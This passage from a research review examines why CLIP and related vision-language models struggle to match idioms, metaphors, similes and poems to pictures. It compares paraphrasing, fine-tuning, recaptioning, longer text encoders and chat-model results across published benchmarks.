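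On the English development set, a CLIP baseline ranked the right picture first 26.7% of the time. The version with paraphrases scored 60.0%. Adding a language model's judgement of whether the sentence was idiomatic, without paraphrasing, gave 40.0%. The set seems to be the same 15 items as in 2025, so these scores correspond to 4, 9 and 6 right answers.

Part of the gain may come from changes other than paraphrasing. The improved system also replaced an OpenCLIP encoder with SigLIP2 and combined the picture scores with scores for written captions of the pictures. SigLIP models also did much better than OpenCLIP on Bingham's tangrams, where nobody rewrote the descriptions.

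The paraphrases came from a handmade list of about 50 English idioms, which was little use for the other languages in the 2026 test. That probably explains much of PolyFrame's 16% on idiomatic sentences. *DCSN-NLP at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (Cotigă and Nisioi, 2026) presents a system without this limit. A language model writes a description of the literal meaning and an explanation of the idiomatic one, and three CLIP models use these texts to narrow the five pictures down to two. The language model then makes the final choice. The system scored 46% on idiomatic sentences, but only part of that result is due to the CLIP models.

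Two entries from 2025 also used this approach. Badran, Nawar and El-Makky (2025), in *AlexUNLP-NB at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, replaced idioms with plain equivalents, so that "dirty money" became "illegal money". Their system was one of the three that got 14 of 15 right. Markchom, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UoR-NCL at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, had a language model explain the meaning of each phrase, and found that CLIP ranked pictures better with the explanations than with the phrases themselves. Fine-tuning the embeddings worked less well than leaving them unchanged.

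If the encoders stay the same, rewriting a query changes only the text embedding. So when a rewrite moves the right picture to first place, the picture's embedding must already have contained enough to distinguish it from the others, and the failure was in the original text embedding. The embedding of "dirty money" presumably reflected dirt and banknotes more than crime. Pickard and colleagues suggest that people seldom use idioms in picture captions, so the text encoder had little chance to learn them. They mention "hen party" as a possible exception, because people often photograph hen parties and call them that.

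But rewriting also removes the literal words, and this may matter as much as adding the meaning. In Yosef and colleagues' zero-shot test, CLIP got the definition along with the idiom and still mostly chose literal pictures. PolyFrame's baseline also had short definitions of idioms in its queries. Siddiqui (2026), in *Semantic Contrastive Adaptation for Multimodal Figurative Language Understanding*, added related terms from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to the idioms' definitions, such as "confess" for "spill the beans". Accuracy on idioms was still at most 22%. A text that mentions both confessing and beans still closely matches a picture of beans.

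The Spanish results from Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues may be an accidental test of the same idea. Ecuadorian Spanish was the only one of their five languages in which EVA-CLIP ranked the idiomatic picture first more often than the literal one (37.5% against 23.4%). Some of the Spanish phrases, such as "premio académico" ("academic award"), are hardly idioms. If many of them state their meaning this plainly, using them as queries is much like using rewritten ones.

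AdMIRe's images may also be easier to match to text than images elsewhere. An image generator made them from written descriptions of visible scenes, and the organisers dropped phrases that were hard to draw, such as "kangaroo court". A good paraphrase can therefore name much of what the right picture shows, but a poem about loveliness may have no paraphrase that names anything in the photograph someone paired with it. Rewriting can also add little to doodle labels, which are already plain words such as "saxophone".

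### Tuning the image side or the text side

Siddiqui's main experiment changed CLIP itself, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

$$W=W_0+\alpha AB$$

Training changes only A and B, and α is a fixed scale. Each training example consists of a phrase, a figurative picture and a literal picture, and the loss falls as the figurative picture's similarity to the phrase rises above the literal picture's. Siddiqui chose the literal pictures that the original CLIP scored highest, because these most needed to be ranked lower.

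The table shows percent accuracy on Yosef and colleagues' test, with definitions included for idioms. The trained versions apply the corrections to the last three layers of one or both encoders. "Attention" refers to the part of a layer that combines information from different words or image patches, and "projection" to the final step that produces the embedding.

| Part of CLIP trained | Idioms | Metaphors | Closed similes | Open similes |
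| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 23 | 45 | 38 |
| Text attention | 69 | 31 | 63 | 56 |
| Text attention and projection | 70 | 42 | 65 | 58 |
| Image attention | 71 | 45 | 68 | 62 |
| Image attention and projection | 68 | 46 | 63 | 55 |
| All of these | 72 | 48 | 64 | 60 |

Siddiqui concludes that figurative understanding depends mainly on changing the visual representations. The idiom scores don't support this, because training either encoder gives about 70%. On metaphors, training image attention works much better than training text attention alone, but the gap shrinks to 3 points when training includes the text projection, and the test has only 35 metaphors. Still, training the image encoder shouldn't have helped if it was already entirely adequate, unless it learned a shortcut.

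There are signs of such a shortcut. The fully trained model scored 72% on idioms whether or not it was given the definition, whereas definitions had made a large difference for Yosef and colleagues' classifier. Siddiqui also tested the model on 249 idioms in Hindi, Arabic, French, Chinese and Spanish, each with one figurative and one literal picture. A multilingual CLIP chose the figurative picture 4 to 29% of the time, depending on the language. The adapted model chose it 69 to 85% of the time, although it had been trained only on English idioms.

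Siddiqui interprets this as transfer between languages. But if the adapted model uses the text encoder of the original ViT-B/32, which was trained mostly on English text, it is hard to see how it could represent the meaning of a Hindi idiom. The scores would be easier to explain if the model generally ranked figurative-looking pictures higher. Adding sentences that use the phrases literally, as AdMIRe does, would show whether it does. Siddiqui also didn't test the adapted model on ordinary photographs and captions, so we don't know how the training affected its performance on them.

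### Fine-tuning for unfamiliar styles

In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied visual domain shift by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder on labelled pictures from five of DomainNet's six styles and testing it on the sixth. They kept the text encoder frozen because a few hundred class names vary much less than web captions, and training on them could damage what the encoder had learned about other words.

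CLIPood differs from standard fine-tuning partly in its loss. With s(x, c) for the similarity between image x and the name of class c, y for the right class, and s(y, c) for the similarity between two class names, the loss for one image is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\gamma\,s(x,y))}{\sum_c\exp\big(\gamma\,[s(x,c)+\lambda(1-s(y,c))]\big)}$$

The term with λ adds a margin to each wrong class's score, which the right class has to overcome. The margin is larger for classes less similar to the right one. To take invented numbers, if λ is 0.3 and "dog" has a similarity of 0.9 to "wolf" and 0.7 to "aeroplane", the margins for a picture of a dog are 0.03 for "wolf" and 0.09 for "aeroplane". The picture therefore has to be further from "aeroplane" than from "wolf", which helps preserve the relations between classes that CLIP learned from captions.

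The other difference is that CLIPood averages the model's original weights with those from throughout training. The table compares it with standard fine-tuning and with WiSE-FT, a simpler method that averages the original weights with the fine-tuned ones. Each row gives accuracy, in percent, on a style absent from fine-tuning.

| Style tested | Standard fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | CLIPood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
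| Clip art | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Infographics | 47.8 | 49.5 | 54.7 |
| Paintings | 68.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Photographs | 80.9 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Quick drawings | 19.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Sketches | 66.5 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| Average | 59.9 | 60.8 | 63.5 |

Without any fine-tuning, CLIP averaged 57.5%, with 46.7% on infographics and 13.8% on quick drawings. CLIPood raised accuracy by 8 points on infographics and 7 on quick drawings, but it still misclassified four out of five quick drawings. Standard fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain on quick drawings.

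### Why fine-tuning erases other abilities

Standard fine-tuning made CLIP slightly worse at photographs. Its accuracy on them was 80.9%, against the 83.4% that Zhang and colleagues measured without training.

The loss measures only how well the model does on the fine-tuning pictures. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses to recognise everything else, and the loss doesn't penalise changes that make it worse at those other things. Longer training or larger steps can move the weights further from their original values and do more damage.

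Averaging the old and new weights limits this damage. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and take a point between them:

$$\theta(a)=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1$$

Near its lowest point, a loss usually rises with roughly the square of the distance from that point. If θ₀ is near the lowest point for the general abilities and θ₁ is near the lowest point for the new task, then θ(a) has a² of the full damage to the general abilities and misses (1 − a)² of the full gain on the new task. Halfway between them, at a = 0.5, the model has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain. Real losses aren't this regular, and the argument only works if fine-tuning doesn't move the weights too far.

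CLIPood applies the same idea throughout training, giving more weight to the models near the beginning and end. With its usual settings, the first and last tenths of training together get about 41% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. The exact scheme matters little, since the DomainNet average only fell from 63.5% to 62.7% when Shu and colleagues kept CLIPood's loss but used WiSE-FT's averaging.

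### Trained classes and new ones

Forgetting can also lower accuracy on classes of the same kind of picture that were left out of training. Shu and colleagues trained on half the classes in each of 11 datasets, including pets, aircraft, food and satellite images, and tested on both halves. They compared CLIPood with CoOp, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns input vectors to replace words like "a photo of a".

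| Method | Average, trained classes | Average, other classes | Satellite images, trained classes | Satellite images, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3 | 74.2 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 92.2 | 54.7 |
| CLIPood | 83.9 | 74.5 | 97.5 | 64.1 |

CoOp lost 11 points of accuracy on classes it wasn't trained on even though CLIP's weights stayed frozen, so freezing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it keeps its general ability. CLIPood avoided this loss but gained almost no accuracy on those classes. On satellite images, labelled examples raised accuracy on the trained classes by 41 points and didn't change it on the others.

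Fine-tuning can help a lot with new material if it is similar enough to the training examples. Shu and colleagues tested their method on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, using camera locations left out of training. It raised accuracy from 33.4% to 60.4%, and standard fine-tuning did equally well. Photographs from a new location are still of the same kind and show the same kinds of animals, whereas quick drawings have little in common with the other DomainNet styles. Kempf and colleagues' model had to be trained on quick drawings of the tested objects.

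Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may help little where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is extremely poor, since there may be no useful knowledge to preserve. The idiom studies tested transfer only to other figurative phrases with similar kinds of pictures. Neither Yosef and colleagues nor Siddiqui tested a trained model on poems, so it isn't known whether learning from idioms would help with poems.

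## Whether richer captions and stronger language encoders close the gap

Fine-tuning on idioms can't show what CLIP would have learned from better captions during pre-training. To find out, some researchers have rewritten the captions of whole pre-training datasets. Others have replaced CLIP's text encoder with a large language model. Both changes make CLIP much better at matching pictures with long, detailed descriptions, but there is very little evidence on whether they help with poems or idioms. Chat models that accept images now do far better than CLIP on idioms, but they differ from CLIP in so many ways that the reason is unclear.

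### A billion rewritten captions

In recaptioning, a vision-language model writes a new caption for each training image, to replace or supplement the one from the web. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* did this for the roughly 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B. Its captioner combined the language model LLaMA-3 with CLIP's own image encoder and was instructed to "be as descriptive as possible". The average caption grew from 10 words to 49. For example, the new caption for a picture originally captioned just "Western Kingbird" describes a small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak on a brown branch.

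They then trained CLIP models from scratch on the same images with different mixtures of web and new captions. Each time an image came up, the model got one of its two captions at random, with fixed odds. The table shows, in percent, the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and how often they ranked the right match first on COCO.

| Training captions | ImageNet | COCO, finding the image | COCO, finding the caption |
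| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New captions only | 36.0 | 34.1 | 53.0 |
| 10% web captions | 58.4 | 40.5 | 60.9 |
| 50% web captions | 67.2 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| 80% web captions | 69.2 | 42.2 | 61.5 |
| Web captions only | 69.7 | 37.7 | 57.3 |
| Both captions joined into one text | 43.3 | 35.6 | 57.8 |

Mixtures of web and generated captions beat either kind alone at retrieval, and a mixture with 80% web captions loses only half a point on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that web captions keep the model from adapting too closely to the generated ones. The kingbird example suggests a more specific reason, since the generated caption describes the bird but omits its name, which classifying ImageNet images requires.

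Missing names can't be the whole explanation, though. Joining the two captions into one text restored the names, but accuracy on ImageNet was only 43.3%. A model trained this way never gets a short text, whereas ImageNet prompts are only a few words long. Even a mix with only 10% web captions supplies both names and short texts, which probably explains why it helps so much.

The new captions helped most with long descriptions. On Urban1K, a set of 1,000 city pictures with paragraph-length captions, a model trained on the mixture with 80% web captions found the right picture 87.3% of the time, against 50.9% for one trained only on web captions. Another model generated Urban1K's captions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with machine-written prose. On a test of matching attributes to objects, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 66.4%.

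Later work has mostly looked for better ways to combine the two kinds of caption. *SuperCLIP* (2025) confirms that raising the share of long captions tends to make CLIP worse, and suggests that the contrastive loss can't make full use of them. It instead uses short captions for the contrastive loss and long ones for a second task, in which the image encoder predicts the caption's words. According to *OpenVision 2* (2025), the original recipe for OpenVision, a family of open image encoders, pairs each image with both its web caption and a generated one, and also trains the model to predict the generated caption. *OpenVision* (2025) reports that using only web captions for the prediction task lowered scores on most tests of image understanding.

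More captions per image don't always help. In *MobileCLIP2* (2025), most of the benefit of five generated captions came from the first one or two. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, training the text encoder on five short captions per image instead of one raised accuracy at finding COCO's short captions from 34.0% to 36.6%, but lowered accuracy on DOCCI, which has long descriptions, from 38.4% to 30.2%.

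### Longer but still mostly literal

Recaptioning mostly adds visible detail. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, compared original and rewritten captions with a fixed limit on the amount of text. They used two language models as judges to count the separate claims in each caption that the image supported. In four comparisons across different datasets, the rewritten captions contained 3.4 to 6.4 more supported claims each. This is a good measure of how fully a caption describes a picture, but a figurative caption, such as one that calls an empty street a forgotten promise, would score low on it.

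Generated captions often mention a mood. One beach photograph had the web caption "siesta key florida picture", and its generated caption described "a bustling beach scene" with a lively atmosphere. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* includes captions from other datasets that mention "a serene moment at a zoo" and "a lively street market". These are stock phrases, but a model trained on them would be more likely to learn to represent serenity than one trained on "giraffes, zoo". Recaptioning therefore partly addresses the omission of moods as well as the shortness of web captions.

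It may also produce captions that are more literal on average than the web captions they replace, though nobody seems to have measured this. Alikhani and colleagues found that captioning models gave fewer opinions and less background than people did. A captioner that works only from the picture is also unlikely to reproduce a pun or a line of verse from the web page.

The COCO gains are consistent with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that plain, descriptive captions train CLIP better than ordinary web text, but they don't show what training on a billion figurative captions would do. The recaptioning study also didn't test poems, metaphors or idioms, so we don't know how even its literal captions affect performance on them.

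### How much of a poem CLIP can use

CLIP's text encoder uses a learned vector to mark each token's position in the text. It has only 77 of these vectors, so anything after the 77th token is cut off. Since most training captions were short, training also did little to adjust the vectors for the later positions.

In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a caption CLIP uses. They gave it longer and longer portions of detailed descriptions of 200 similar city scenes and checked how often it found the right match. CLIP's accuracy rose only slowly after the first 20 tokens. Their own model, fine-tuned on long captions, kept improving as the same descriptions got longer, so the later text did contain useful information.

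The poems in MultiM-Poem average about 41 words, or about six words to a line. To convert words to tokens, we can use the captions in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026), which are about 50 words long plus a short template such as "a photo of a [class name]". They average 60.4 tokens, or roughly 1.1 per word. At that rate, the calculation for a poem is

$$41\times 1.1\approx 45\ \text{tokens},\qquad \frac{20}{1.1}\approx 18\ \text{words}\approx 3\ \text{lines}$$

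An average poem therefore fits within the limit of 77 tokens, even with the two markers for its start and end. But the first 20 tokens cover only about three of its seven lines. Unusual words and heavy punctuation use more tokens, so for some poems the first 20 would cover closer to two lines. The opening "What is lovely never dies, but passes into other loveliness" takes more than half of the 20.

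The 20-token figure isn't a sharp cut-off, and it comes from descriptions that usually begin with a summary of the scene. To separate the effects of position and content, *CLIP Is Shortsighted* took the first two sentences of DOCCI's descriptions, which average 47 tokens, about the same as a poem, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. This added no information but lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, including CLIP and OpenCLIP. Swapping the two sentences also lowered it. A poem whose most helpful image comes in the last line is probably at a similar disadvantage.

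Simple fine-tuning on long captions, an obvious remedy, makes CLIP worse at other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues stretched all of CLIP's position vectors to cover longer texts and fine-tuned it, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 13.1 points. They think the image embedding came to represent every detail regardless of importance, so it matched short texts less well. In Schrodi and colleagues' theory, short captions have the opposite effect.

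Long-CLIP avoids most of the damage in two ways. It leaves the first 20 position vectors unchanged and stretches only the other 57, for a total of 248. During training, it matches the full image embedding with the long caption, and a version reduced to its main components with a one-sentence summary. Training on about a million long captions improved recall by 25% on long texts and 6% on short ones, without any loss in classification.

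Long-CLIP still relies heavily on the opening of a caption. Moving the first sentence to fourth place lowered its accuracy on DOCCI by 9.7%, and removing it lowered accuracy by 17.1%. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* presents a version that was trained without the summary sentences and depends less on sentence order. Either model would be easy to run on the poem test, but there seem to be no published results, so we can't yet tell how many of CLIP's errors on poems come from lines it hardly uses.

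The length problem also affects how CLIP scores captions. In the recaptioning study, CLIP scored the web captions and the new ones about equally (50.4 against 49.6), while Long-CLIP scored the new ones much higher (89.9 against 10.1). Each pair of numbers adds up to 100, so they are probably preference shares rather than similarities. A filter based on CLIP's scores would give the longer captions little advantage.

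### Language models as text encoders

A large language model can process much longer texts than CLIP's text encoder and has learned from far more poems and idioms. *LLM2CLIP* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Simply plugging in the language model doesn't work, because it has learned to predict the next word, which doesn't require captions of different pictures to have clearly different embeddings. Huang and colleagues therefore first trained it to give two captions of the same image similar embeddings and captions of different images different ones. They then froze it, added a small adapter, and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to match its output. The table shows the percentage of queries for which several versions ranked the right match first, averaged over tests with short and long captions.

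| Text encoder | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP's own, no further training | 74.4 | 72.0 |
| CLIP's own, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without caption training | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, with caption training | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with caption training | 80.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with caption training | 84.8 | 81.0 |

In the second row, which is the control, further training hardly helped CLIP with its own text encoder, so most of the gain must come from the language model. This may be partly because the language model can use the whole of a long caption. The gains were largest on long descriptions, but there were also gains on short captions. In the main experiments, CLIP's ViT-L/14 version found the right COCO image 56.4% of the time, up from 36.5%.

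*Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) compares five 7-billion-parameter language models and also concludes that they need contrastive fine-tuning before they work well as text encoders. In Huang and colleagues' test, replacing the text encoder with a language model slightly lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 75.5% to 74.3%, although a classifier trained on the image embeddings did slightly better than before. *ProCLIP* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on limited data can make the image encoder drift and lose some of its general ability.

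A better text encoder may not produce a better image encoder. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that enlarging CLIP's text encoder raised zero-shot accuracy but barely improved a classifier trained on the image embeddings. If an image embedding hardly represents a concept such as loneliness, even a text encoder that represents it perfectly has little to match it with.

Huang and colleagues' retrieval tests all use descriptive captions, so they don't show whether the language model still understands idioms after training on pairs of captions. It might not, because this training rewards the model for keeping what two descriptions of a picture have in common, which is mostly visible objects. Huang and colleagues added 1.5 million pairs of ordinary texts to the training data to preserve the model's general understanding of language, but it's unclear whether this is enough to preserve its understanding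 of idioms like "spill the beans".

The closest evidence on figurative text comes from BGE-VL-MLLM, the embedding model, larger than CLIP, that Alomari and colleagues tested. Before fine-tuning, it was about twice as accurate on literal captions as on figurative ones, while CLIP was 2.7 times as accurate on literal captions. The relative gap is smaller for BGE-VL-MLLM, but it also did much better than CLIP on literal captions, so most of its advantage isn't specific to figurative language.

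### A literal preference in eight models

*More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026) tests whether newer and larger models still favour literal pictures. It uses 100 two-word phrases from the AdMIRe competition, such as "night owl" and "cold shoulder", each with a literal and an idiomatic picture. It also introduces DIVA, a simplified set of the same pictures, which an image generator redrew as flat icons with thick outlines and few colours.

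The first measure subtracts a model's score for the idiomatic picture from its score for the literal one, given only the phrase:

$$b(t)=S(v_{\text{lit}},t)-S(v_{\text{id}},t)$$

A positive value means a literal preference. For CLIP-type models, S is the cosine similarity. For open chat models, it is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture fits, and for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it is the model's stated confidence.

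The median was positive for all eight models, with both the detailed pictures and the icons. Scale alone didn't remove the preference. On the detailed pictures, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, had a value of 0.258, slightly higher than the 0.241 for the much smaller SigLIP 2. Among the open chat models, the value fell from 0.169 for one with 7 billion parameters to 0.131 for one with 78 billion, but these models also differ in their training. GPT-5's value was only 0.058, though He points out that stated confidence and cosine similarity aren't on the same scale.

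The values for the CLIP-type models are surprisingly large. LAION's filter accepted any English pair with a similarity of at least 0.28, so a typical difference of about 0.25 between two pictures for the same phrase is hard to explain unless He rescaled the scores. The direction of the preference is more reliable, since Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues found the same one for EVA-CLIP in English. In both tests the phrases appeared without a surrounding sentence, so preferring the literal picture isn't necessarily a mistake.

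A second test does have right answers, and its scores can be compared across all the models. He gave each model a short description of the intended meaning and five pictures to choose from. The table shows the percentage of correct choices; random guessing would score 20%.

| Models | Detailed pictures | Icons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-type (SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP 2) | 42.3 | 58.7 |
| Open chat models (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision) | 61.8 | 74.2 |
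| GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.5 | 91.3 |

Paraphrasing an idiom to spell out its meaning is not always enough for the CLIP-type models, which still chose wrongly more than half the time on the detailed pictures.

He suggests that realistic detail makes models more likely to interpret an image literally. But three annotators chose the best of four candidate icons and rejected any that didn't preserve the meaning, so the icons may show the meaning more clearly. He also acknowledges that the models may be more familiar with the flat style. Whatever the explanation, CLIP has trouble with simple drawings such as doodles, but a clean icon can be easier for it than a detailed picture.

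### Similes drawn literally

Wang and colleagues show that a language model doesn't automatically stop an image generator from taking similes literally. They used 1,576 similes built around 80 kinds of object that a detector can recognise, and counted how often the object used for comparison appeared in the picture.

| Generator | Text encoder | Object drawn literally (%) | After up to five new attempts (%) |
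| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamlike | CLIP | 29.8 | 12.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP and T5 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
| FLUX | CLIP and T5 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| PixArt | T5 | 49.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-Image | Large language model | 61.4 | 24.4 |

T5 is a language model trained only on text. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took each picture that contained the object and redrew it up to five times, stopping when the object was gone. Qwen-Image improved most, so it often draws the same simile differently on different attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61.4% chance of including the object, only about 5% of the similes would produce it in all six attempts. The actual figure was 24%, so some similes lead to a literal picture much more consistently than others.

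They also generated pictures from each intermediate layer of the text encoders. In the CLIP encoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the object first appeared on average 8 to 15% of the way through and was present in 67 to 77% of the layers. In Qwen-Image's language model, it first appeared about 68% of the way through and was present in only 19% of the layers, but it usually remained in the final picture. CLIP's text encoder seems to represent the named object almost from the start, which fits its tendency to interpret text literally in matching tests. But Qwen-Image drew the object most often, so how a generator uses the text encoder's output must matter too.

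Dreamlike's rate of showing the object fell to 8.9% when Wang and colleagues used earlier layers of its text encoder for the pictures that had shown it. This drop does not prove that the earlier layers capture the sentence's meaning better. They may carry less of its meaning altogether, in which case the stone would disappear without the bread looking any harder.

### Where chat models have overtaken CLIP

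Chat models are now clearly better than CLIP at choosing pictures for idioms, as He's second test and the AdMIRe results show. The chat models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may well do better.

Current chat models seem to have no comparable scores on the two datasets most often used to show CLIP's weakness, Yosef and colleagues' IRFL and the metaphor set HAIVMet. *HEMM* (2024) includes IRFL's similes but shows a model one picture at a time and asks whether it matches, so its scores can't be compared with CLIP's results with four candidates. *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (2024) also reuses existing figurative datasets, but its task is to judge whether a picture supports or contradicts a caption and to explain why, which CLIP can't do by itself. There also seem to be no results for chat models on matching poems to photographs.

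One recent benchmark, *M³R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), appears to show almost no progress. It tests whether models can tell if an advertisement or social media post contains a metaphor. On 1,000 items, CLIP was right 54.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52.9%. About half of the items contain a metaphor, so all three scores are close to chance.

This doesn't mean that CLIP is nearly as good as GPT-5.5. Jiang and colleagues had five chat models, including GPT-5.5, label a larger collection, and kept the items on which the models disagreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out most items that are easy for chat models, but not necessarily those that are easy for CLIP. CLIP also can't answer these questions without a trained classifier on top. The results do show that difficult metaphors remain hard for chat models. GPT-5.5 got the metaphor, both of its concepts and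 the sentiment correct on only 18.4% of the items. Jiang and colleagues also examined 100 errors by the older GPT-4o, and attributed 43 to relying on slogans and other text while ignoring the picture.

Chat models can also err in the opposite direction from CLIP. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a text-only test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 95% of figurative uses but only 59% of literal ones. People were right on 97% and 89%, respectively. With pictures, the AdMIRe winner had more trouble with idiomatic sentences than with literal ones. Even for these models, knowing what an idiom means is evidently a separate problem from recognising a picture of that meaning.

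### Too many differences at once

GPT-5 differs from CLIP in its training data, size and design, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about it to estimate the effect of each. Its success is compatible with any of the three explanations for CLIP's errors. It may have learned from better captions, from more examples of idioms in text, or from training that taught it to extract the information needed to answer a question.

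CLIP and chat models differ in several ways in design alone. CLIP gives each picture one embedding and scores it separately. A chat model can process all the candidate pictures together with the question, and can work out a plain paraphrase before it answers. Many chat models also use a CLIP-type image encoder, but take its separate outputs for different parts of the picture rather than the single embedding. If one of these models picks the right picture where CLIP fails, the image encoder must have captured enough information to identify it, but CLIP's single embedding may have lost that information.

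Processing images and text together isn't enough, since ViLT did so and was no better than CLIP on Yosef and colleagues' metaphors. Size isn't enough either, at least in models of CLIP's design, as EVA-CLIP shows. Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to separate the remaining possibilities. Huang and colleagues nearly did this when they swapped text encoders, and the recaptioning study did it by changing the captions while keeping the images. Testing both sets of models on idioms with literal distractors, and on real poems, would show whether either change helps with figurative language.
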